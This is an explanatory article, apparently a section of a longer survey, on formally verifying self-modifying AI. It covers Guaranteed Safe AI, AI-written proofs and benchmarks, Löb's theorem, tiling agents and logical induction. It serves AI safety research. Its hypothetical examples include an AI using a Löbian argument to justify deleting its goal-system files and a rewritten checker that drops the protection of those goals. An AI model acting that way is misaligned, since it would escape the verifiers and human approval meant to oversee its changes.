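The comparison depends on what "40% safety" means. If a partial measure has a 40% chance of keeping an AI safe permanently, the arithmetic is right. If it reduces the risk of each self-modification, the remaining risk accumulates, and after enough edits the chance that the AI is still safe could be close to zero. That favours proof for an AI that will rewrite itself a billion times, and the partial measure for an AI that will rewrite itself ten times with people watching.

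### Guaranteed Safe AI

The debate returned in a new form after trained neural networks became the leading approach to AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the outside world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that, according to the world model, the AI satisfies the specification, or at least gives a quantitative bound on the risk that it does not.

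Under this framework, an AI that controls a chemical plant might propose a schedule for the valves, together with a proof that the pressure will stay below the limit. A small program checks the proof and blocks the schedule if the proof fails. Checking a proof doesn't require great intelligence, even if finding one does, so a simple, trusted program can supervise a much more capable AI. Nobody has to understand the AI's weights, because the proof is about the schedule. Yudkowsky had wanted proofs about an AI's own reasoning, which nobody knows how to obtain for a large network.

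Andrew Dickson criticised such plans in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argued that proofs are about symbols and can't give full guarantees about the physical world, and that nobody has detailed enough models of the most worrying domains to prove much about them. For example, proponents had hoped to prevent machines that make DNA from ever producing something dangerous, but proving a DNA sequence harmless would require a model of what it might do in a human body. Dickson also pointed out that a proof doesn't show that the physical machine matches its design, so somebody would still have to inspect the machine.

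Dalrymple and colleagues recognised that building the world model would be hard. The model doesn't have to be exact, just as bridge engineers use cautious estimates of wind and traffic instead of predicting each gust and lorry. This approach works for the chemical plant because people know which quantities matter. It is much less convincing for an AI that talks to millions of people, because the specification would have to define harm and the world model would have to predict how people react.

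Part of Dickson's objection doesn't apply to self-modification, because whether an edit changes the code that holds an AI's goals doesn't depend on biology or psychology. That favours Yudkowsky's plan to guarantee only the AI's criterion for choosing actions, provided the criterion exists as readable code. In a trained network, the criterion is spread across billions of weights, and researchers can so far prove only fairly simple properties of networks, mostly small ones. For a coding agent of the 2020s, a proof could therefore protect the permission checks and the checker around the network much more easily than the network's own goals.

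### Proofs written by AI

The seL4 figures show how much effort proof takes when people do most of the work. Language models can now write both the code and the proof. Even an unreliable model's proof is unusually safe to accept because a verifier rejects it if a step is wrong, so a model can fail 99 times and still produce a valid proof on the next attempt.

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, gave language models formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in three languages. The models solved 82% of the problems in Dafny, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean, which mathematicians also use for proofs. Dafny and Verus send much of the reasoning to an automatic solver, whereas a Lean proof usually has to spell out more of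 it. The problems also differed between languages, so the percentages don't exactly measure how hard each language is.

The best score on an older Dafny test rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. In that test, the program already exists and the model only has to add the hints the verifier needs. Most of these problems are small, but a self-modifying AI would need proofs about a large program whose parts depend on one another. *VeriSoftBench* (2026) tests this kind of proof with 500 tasks from real verification projects in Lean. Models trained for mathematics did not do as well on these tasks as on mathematics, and they had more trouble with proofs that relied on many other definitions in the same project.

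In early 2026, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, described a larger result. Kim Morrison had used Claude to translate zlib, a widely used compression program, into Lean and prove that decompressing compressed data gives back the original. People had expected such work to need experts for much longer. Kiran Gopinathan then tested the program with large numbers of unusual inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code. He did find a memory error in Lean's runtime, the software that runs Lean programs, and a way to crash an unverified part of the program that reads archive files. Both faults were just outside what had been proved, as in the systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied.

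### Deciding what to prove

If proofs become easy to produce, more of the remaining mistakes will be in the specifications. For example, the theorem about zlib would also hold for a "compressor" and "decompressor" that both return their input unchanged, since the original data would always come back, even though they would save no space. People who read the theorem can see this at once, but only because they know what compression is for.

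A specification can also be long. The abstract specification of seL4 has about 4,900 lines, more than half as many as the C code, and the team changed it about 300 times during the proof. Some of these changes only made the proof easier, but others corrected the design. So proving a program correct can expose mistakes in its specification, especially when the two conflict. But the proof won't expose a misunderstanding that both are based on, and such a misunderstanding is more likely if an AI writes both.

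Language models have been better at writing specifications than one might expect, but not good enough to trust. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested models separately on writing code, specifications and proofs in Lean. With one attempt at each task, the best model wrote a correct and complete specification about half the time and completed fewer than 5% of the proofs. Proof was the main obstacle then, but models can practise it without human help because a verifier can detect wrong proofs. No comparable tool can detect a specification that isn't what somebody wanted. Russell and colleagues noted that correct specifications can be harder to write than correct code, and that nobody can verify them in the same way because there is no separate formal definition of "beneficial" to compare them with.

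People can still check a specification informally. They can ask an AI for the strangest program that would satisfy it, or prove that it rules out some behaviour they know they don't want. Yudkowsky considered a grander version, in which a Last Judge would look at the future an AI would bring about and answer only yes or no. The judge would only have to recognise a bad future, without defining a good one. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that this would be necessary and thought it would be difficult to set up safely, partly because even a good future might horrify someone from the present.

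For some edits, the old code can serve as the specification. Suppose the AI had to prove that its 30-second checker would accept exactly the same edits as the old one. The proof would fail as long as the new checker reused Monday's result on Tuesday. It would also fail because the new checker lacked the old one's line protecting the goal system, even though the written specification omitted that protection. Once the AI corrected both problems, the proof would succeed, but it wouldn't show that people were about to stop reading the log.

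This method works for changes that should affect only speed or size. It preserves every fault in the old code, and it can't be used to verify an edit that makes the AI more intelligent, because a better planner has to choose different plans. For those edits, somebody has to write down which differences are improvements.

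## Why a reasoning system has trouble trusting a successor as strong as itself

Suppose somebody specifies perfectly which differences are improvements, and the AI only has to prove that its new planner makes those and no others. The AI still faces a problem in logic if the new planner will itself act on proofs.

Imagine an AI that takes an action only after proving, in some formal system S, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system, but finds proofs faster. The successor will take thousands of actions, each based on a proof the AI hasn't seen. The AI can't work through those proofs in advance, because it would then have done the successor's thinking already. It needs a general argument instead:

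1. The successor acts only when it has proved in S that the action is safe.
2. Whatever S proves is true.
3. So every action the successor takes will be safe.

The AI can establish the first line by reading the successor's code. S can't prove the second line unless S is inconsistent, in which case it can prove anything. This is true even though the second line seems harmless, since the AI already relies on S for its own actions.

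Some rewrites don't need the second line. If the AI can show that its 30-second checker gives the same verdicts as the old one, it knows that the replacement is no less safe, whether or not S is reliable. The problem arises when a successor will reach new conclusions.

### Löb's theorem

A formal system consists of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving further statements from them. Statements and proofs are strings of symbols, so a logician can give each one a code number, and a system that can handle ordinary arithmetic can then express claims about its own proofs. Write □X for the claim "S proves X". The AI wants to know that □X → X, or "if S proves X, then X is true", for every statement X. In 1955, the logician Martin Löb published a theorem that stands in its way:

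If S proves □X → X, then S proves X.

A consistent system can prove "if this system proves X, then X is true" only for statements X that it can already prove. This doesn't help an AI trust a successor, because the AI hasn't yet found the successor's proofs.

Löb's proof resembles an old paradox about the sentence "If this sentence is true, the moon is made of cheese." Suppose the sentence is true. Then its condition holds, so the moon is made of cheese. This shows that if the sentence is true, the moon is made of cheese, which is what the sentence says. So the sentence is true, and the moon is made of cheese. Formal systems escape this paradox because they can't define truth for all their own sentences. But they can define provability, and Gödel showed how to build a sentence L that says "If S proves this sentence, then X."

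Now suppose that S proves □X → X for some statement X. It can then reason like this:

1. Suppose S proves L.
2. L says "if S proves L, then X", so S proves that conditional.
3. S can check its own proofs, so it also proves "S proves L".
4. Combining these two results gives a proof of X in S.
5. By the assumption □X → X, X is true.
6. Steps 1 to 5 show that if S proves L, then X is true. That is what L says, so S has now proved L.
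7. S checks this proof and so proves "S proves L".
8. L and step 7 together give X.

In symbols, L is equivalent to □L → X. From this S derives □L → □X, then □L → X by the assumption, then L, then □L, and finally X.

None of these steps depends on what X is. Suppose X is "deleting the goal system's files is safe". If the AI adopts the general principle for its own system, "if I prove that deleting the files is safe, then it is safe" becomes one of its axioms. It can then follow the eight steps to prove that deletion is safe, and its rule allows it to delete the files. It could prove in the same way that deletion is unsafe, or that 2 + 2 = 5, so the principle meant to let the AI trust its successor would let it justify any action.

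The theorem shows only that S can't prove its own reliability, not that S makes mistakes. Everything S proves may still be true, and the AI that uses it may never take an unsafe action. A proof of reliability from S itself would be weak evidence anyway, since a contradictory system can also prove that it is reliable. Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, can't prove its own consistency, but nobody regards this as a reason to expect wrong sums. Standard set theory, which is stronger, does prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

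More intelligence would help an AI find existing proofs sooner, but it wouldn't remove the limit, because this proof doesn't exist. An AI could still rewrite itself a billion times without an error, even though it could never have proved beforehand, in its own system, that it would make none. Löb's theorem is therefore compatible with Yudkowsky's expectation that mistakes become rarer as intelligence grows.

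### Tiling agents and the descending chain

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announced a 2013 draft in which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to self-modifying AI. They used the term "tiling agent" for an agent that would approve building another agent very like itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. They found that the most straightforward way to formalise this runs into the theorem, and called the difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

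One workaround is to give each successor a slightly weaker system. Start with a system S₀ and let S₁ be S₀ plus the statement that whatever S₀ proves is true. Löb's theorem allows this because the added statement is about S₀'s proofs, not S₁'s own. Then let S₂ be S₁ plus the same statement about S₁, and so on. An AI that uses S₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses S₉₉, which can approve one that uses S₉₈. The hundredth successor uses S₀ and can't approve another in this way.

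The loss is small if the number of edits is known in advance. Designers could start with system number one billion, and all the numbered systems do ordinary arithmetic equally well. They could also start with a system that can justify trust in every numbered one, and let the AI choose a number when it builds its first successor. But whatever number it chooses, the levels will eventually run out. An AI also relies on its own later reasoning whenever it leaves itself running, so it may need a level for each decision. At a billion decisions a second, 10¹⁸ levels would last about 32 years. The scheme also has the odd result that an AI must accept less and less mathematics as it becomes more intelligent.

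Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted a chain of agents that could continue without this loss. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) reports that they found two constructions in which each agent can justify activating the next and no agent's proving power falls below a fixed level.

In one of them, roughly speaking, agent number n has the axiom "if n is not the code number of a proof that set theory contradicts itself, then the next agent's system is consistent". Each agent can check its own number by calculation, so it can prove that the next system is consistent. Consistency is enough if the goal is that something bad never happens. If the successor were going to delete the goal files at step 500, a long enough calculation would show it, so a system that had proved the files safe would be inconsistent.

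The drawback is that no agent can prove that all the later numbers will pass the test, so it can approve the next agent but can't prove that the chain will always be able to continue. Its trust also depends on an axiom about set theory that is unrelated to its work. The other construction relies on an unspecified number, an idea that Weaver also used.

A different problem arises when an AI's goal is for something good to happen eventually. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show that such an AI can put off an important task forever, and they call this the procrastination paradox. Suppose an AI has to press a button on any one day and slightly prefers to wait. Tomorrow's version will either press the button or wait, and it will wait only if it has proved that some later version will press it. If today's version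 trusts that proof, it concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it waits. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way about the day after, and no version ever presses the button.

An AI that trusts its successors too little therefore rejects rewrites that are obviously safe, and one that trusts them too much can leave its work undone. The descending chain avoids the second failure because an AI that starts with S₁₀₀ can pass the task on only about 100 times before it reaches a version that can't rely on a later one and has to press the button itself.

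### Acting on somebody else's proof

The obstacle can arise without any self-modification. Weaver imagines a machine that is allowed to act once it has verified some statement, and that builds an assistant to find proofs in the machine's own formal system. The assistant reports that it has proved the statement. The machine can conclude that its system proves the statement, but not that the statement is true. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it has already concluded that the check will succeed.

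The machine may have the same trouble with its own results. It might have a short argument that a proof exists, even though the proof would be astronomically long. Designers can solve both problems by letting the machine act either when it proves that an action is safe or when it proves that such a proof exists.

Weaver found two cases that this change doesn't cover. In one, the machine proves that for each number n it could prove that component n is safe, but it can't prove the single statement that every component is safe. In the other, it proves that "either the action is safe or I can prove that it is safe" without proving either half. A person would act in both cases, but the revised rule doesn't let the machine act.

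Weaver's solution was to add the concept of an assertible statement, one that has a perfect rational justification. The axioms let the machine infer that a statement is assertible from the statement itself, but not the reverse. With that restriction, the system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible without running into Löb's theorem. Designers then let the machine act whenever it proves that "this action is safe" is assertible, which handles all four cases. Weaver also proved that if the original system proves only truths about arithmetic, the enlarged one will never prove a false arithmetical statement or prove that such a statement is assertible.

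This approach requires a weaker logic. The machine can't assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false, since that would bring back a contradiction. It also never proves that assertible statements are true. The designers assume this themselves when they write the machine's rule for acting.

Approving a successor that can act on its own is harder, because the first machine has to accept every judgement the successor might make. Weaver suggested avoiding the problem by letting the successor think but not act. For an AI that edits itself, this could mean putting part of its source code off limits.

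Weaver also worked out a version in which the successor does act. The first machine has to prove that success is assertible, or that it is assertible that success is assertible, and so on through κ₁ layers. The second needs κ₂ layers, the third κ₃, and each κ is one less than the one before. The standard appears to get stricter each time, so each machine can accept the next. But Weaver suggested thinking of κ₁ as a very large number with no specified value, so the standards are in effect the same. He admitted that this was nonstandard and doubted that the problem, as posed, had a standard solution.

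### Vingean reflection

In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares described the general problem as ensuring that an AI reasons reliably about future versions of itself that may be far more intelligent. They named this kind of reasoning after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who argued that people can't predict in detail what a more intelligent mind will do. A chess player who could predict all of a stronger opponent's moves would be just as strong, but even a beginner can predict that a grandmaster will beat them.

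An AI likewise has to judge its successor from general facts about how the successor chooses, without knowing what it will choose. The tiling agents do this with proof. The beginner's prediction rests on evidence and isn't certain, which suggests an AI might avoid the obstacle by using probabilities.

*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* introduced an early attempt at this problem by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. His system gives each mathematical statement a probability and can also form beliefs about its own probabilities, but complete certainty about them would cause a contradiction. One example is the sentence "the system gives this sentence a probability below 50%". If the system were certain that it gave the sentence 40%, it would also be certain that the sentence was true and should give it 100%. Christiano and his colleagues showed that a little imprecision removes the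 conflict. If the system gives a statement a probability strictly between 39% and 41%, it can be certain of that range, but not of the exact figure. They proved that such beliefs are possible, but no computer could calculate them.

### Logical induction and trust in a future self

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a method, computable in principle, for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims. They imagined a market where a share in a claim pays one dollar if the claim turns out to be true. The reasoner sets a price for each share every day, and that price is its probability for the claim. The traders are reasonably fast computer programs. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

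This condition makes the reasoner learn. Suppose it keeps assigning 50% probability to claims of a certain kind, and a fast program can determine that 90% of them are true. The program could profit without limit by buying shares in those claims every day, so a logical inductor must eventually raise its prices. It can do so long before anyone proves the individual claims.

Claims about the reasoner's own future prices are mathematical claims too, since those prices come from a calculation. Garrabrant and colleagues proved a result about them that amounts to self-trust:

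P(X today, given that the later probability of X is above p) ≳ p

If the reasoner assumes today that in a thousand days it will give a claim a probability above 90%, it should now give that claim a probability of at least about 90%. The theorem allows a shortfall that shrinks towards zero as the days go by, and it blurs the 90% cutoff slightly to avoid the paradox about exact self-knowledge. Löb's theorem doesn't forbid this kind of trust, because the reasoner isn't claiming that everything its future self believes is true.

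But this doesn't guarantee that any particular rewrite is safe. The definition of a logical inductor limits a trader's profits, which still allows any finite number of mistakes. A logical inductor may therefore be badly wrong about a million claims, and a single mistake can be enough to make a rewrite disastrous. Even a perfectly calibrated AI that accepted each rewrite with 99.9% confidence would be wrong once in every 1,000 rewrites, and that mistake may be irreversible.

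The theorem also covers only the same program after more days of thinking, not a rewritten one. It deals with beliefs but not decisions, so it doesn't settle whether an AI should install a successor. And the algorithm Garrabrant and colleagues used to show that logical inductors exist is far too slow for practical use.

### Tiling with probabilities

An agent that uses probabilities can escape Löb's theorem and still want to replace itself. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that the theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning, but note that he didn't show that such agents tile. They tried to show this themselves. In their definition, one version of an agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance.

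An agent that follows updateless decision theory asks what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. In the simpler form of the theory, the agent chooses its response to each situation separately, which can give it a good reason to rewrite itself. For example, an agent might have to choose between a red and a green button twice, with its memory erased in between. Two green choices earn it $10, two red choices earn it $5, and one of each earns it nothing. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, then red is worth $4 on average and green only $2. It therefore chooses red, although it would earn more if it could rewrite itself to choose green both times.

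A more elaborate kind of agent chooses its responses to all situations together. Demski and colleagues proved that it never strictly prefers to modify itself if its success depends only on how it behaves. They found this proof unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in advance with a single calculation, so no version of it has to trust another. A real agent could not plan all its behavior in one calculation.

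They also proved a result for the simpler form, in which the agent knows how its later self will decide but not what it will choose. The proof relies on strong assumptions. Each self-modification may change the response to only one situation, and it may not force further modifications. The agent must not expect problems like the one with the buttons, and it must never underestimate how good its later choice will be, even though it doesn't know what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compared this last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

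They called their results sketches and hoped that logical induction could replace the assumption about perfect estimates. One difficulty is that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, which is awkward for an agent that tries to follow commitments it would have made at the start. Another is that, at any time, it has given probabilities to only finitely many statements, and a full description of its beliefs would be longer than any of those statements. They conjectured that some extra conditions would lead to more realistic, "if still woefully unrealistic", tiling results.

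### The dispute over relevance

Some researchers think the obstacle shows that the theory of reliable self-improvement is incomplete. In 2015, Russell and colleagues listed verifying systems that repeatedly modify themselves as a research problem, because a powerful formal system can't verify a similar one "in the obvious way". Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* includes Vingean reflection among four problems to solve in designing highly reliable agents. On this view, if nobody can explain how even an ideal reasoner could justifiably trust its successor, designers have little basis for saying that a real AI's trust is justified.

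An AI that required a proof of safety for each edit would miss too many safe edits for this to be a reasonable policy. The obstacle affects almost every rewrite that produces an equally strong reasoner free to act on its own proofs, and self-improvement needs those rewrites most. Limited memory and computing power don't remove the obstacle, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for reasoners that consider only proofs up to a certain length.

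Others doubt that the obstacle is real. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* treats an agent's trust in a formal system as a belief about how the system's symbols relate to the world, and doesn't add that belief to the axioms. A reader objected that the original proofs still seemed to work, and asked how a belief outside the axioms could affect what the agent does. Designers can answer this by changing the rule for acting, as Weaver did, but they then have to decide for themselves that the system deserves trust.

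For many practical designs, it may be enough to keep a small proof verifier fixed and let the AI rewrite everything else, as long as nothing acts without the verifier's approval. Designers could check the verifier using stronger mathematics than it contains, or trust it because people have used its axioms for a century without finding a contradiction. The AI would never need to prove that its own system is reliable, but it would need its designers' approval to replace the verifier, including for a change like the 30-second checker.

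People trust each other's reasoning without proof that it is reliable. A mathematician uses a colleague's theorem because the colleague is usually right and others have checked it, and a company adopts a new compiler after testing it. The self-editing agents of 2025 and 2026, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, mostly rely on tests too. They don't have to prove that everything their successors prove is true, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent them from adopting those successors.

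This is a good argument that self-improvement can go ahead without solving the obstacle, as the experiments have already shown, but a weaker one that it can be safe over a very long series of edits. Someone who relied on ordinary judgement to rewrite their own mind would probably either stop after a modest number of changes or end up with different values. Proof appeals to people who want a billion changes because testing can't justify that much confidence.

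Demski and colleagues point out that an agent also can't fully learn from experience how good a permanent change is, because the consequences continue forever and the agent has seen only a finite part of them. An edit that looks good for 1,000 steps might fail at step 1,001, and later versions might not be able to reverse it.

In October 2026, Pu and colleagues treated trust between versions mainly as a question of what evidence to collect. They want researchers to reassess their tests and safeguards whenever an AI changes its method of improvement, because the change may invalidate earlier checks. They also propose paired continuations, in which researchers compare further improvement under the old and revised methods on equal budgets. In the studies they reviewed, researchers testing revised methods had focused more on gains in ability than on whether the system still obeyed its constraints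 and whether people could still intervene.
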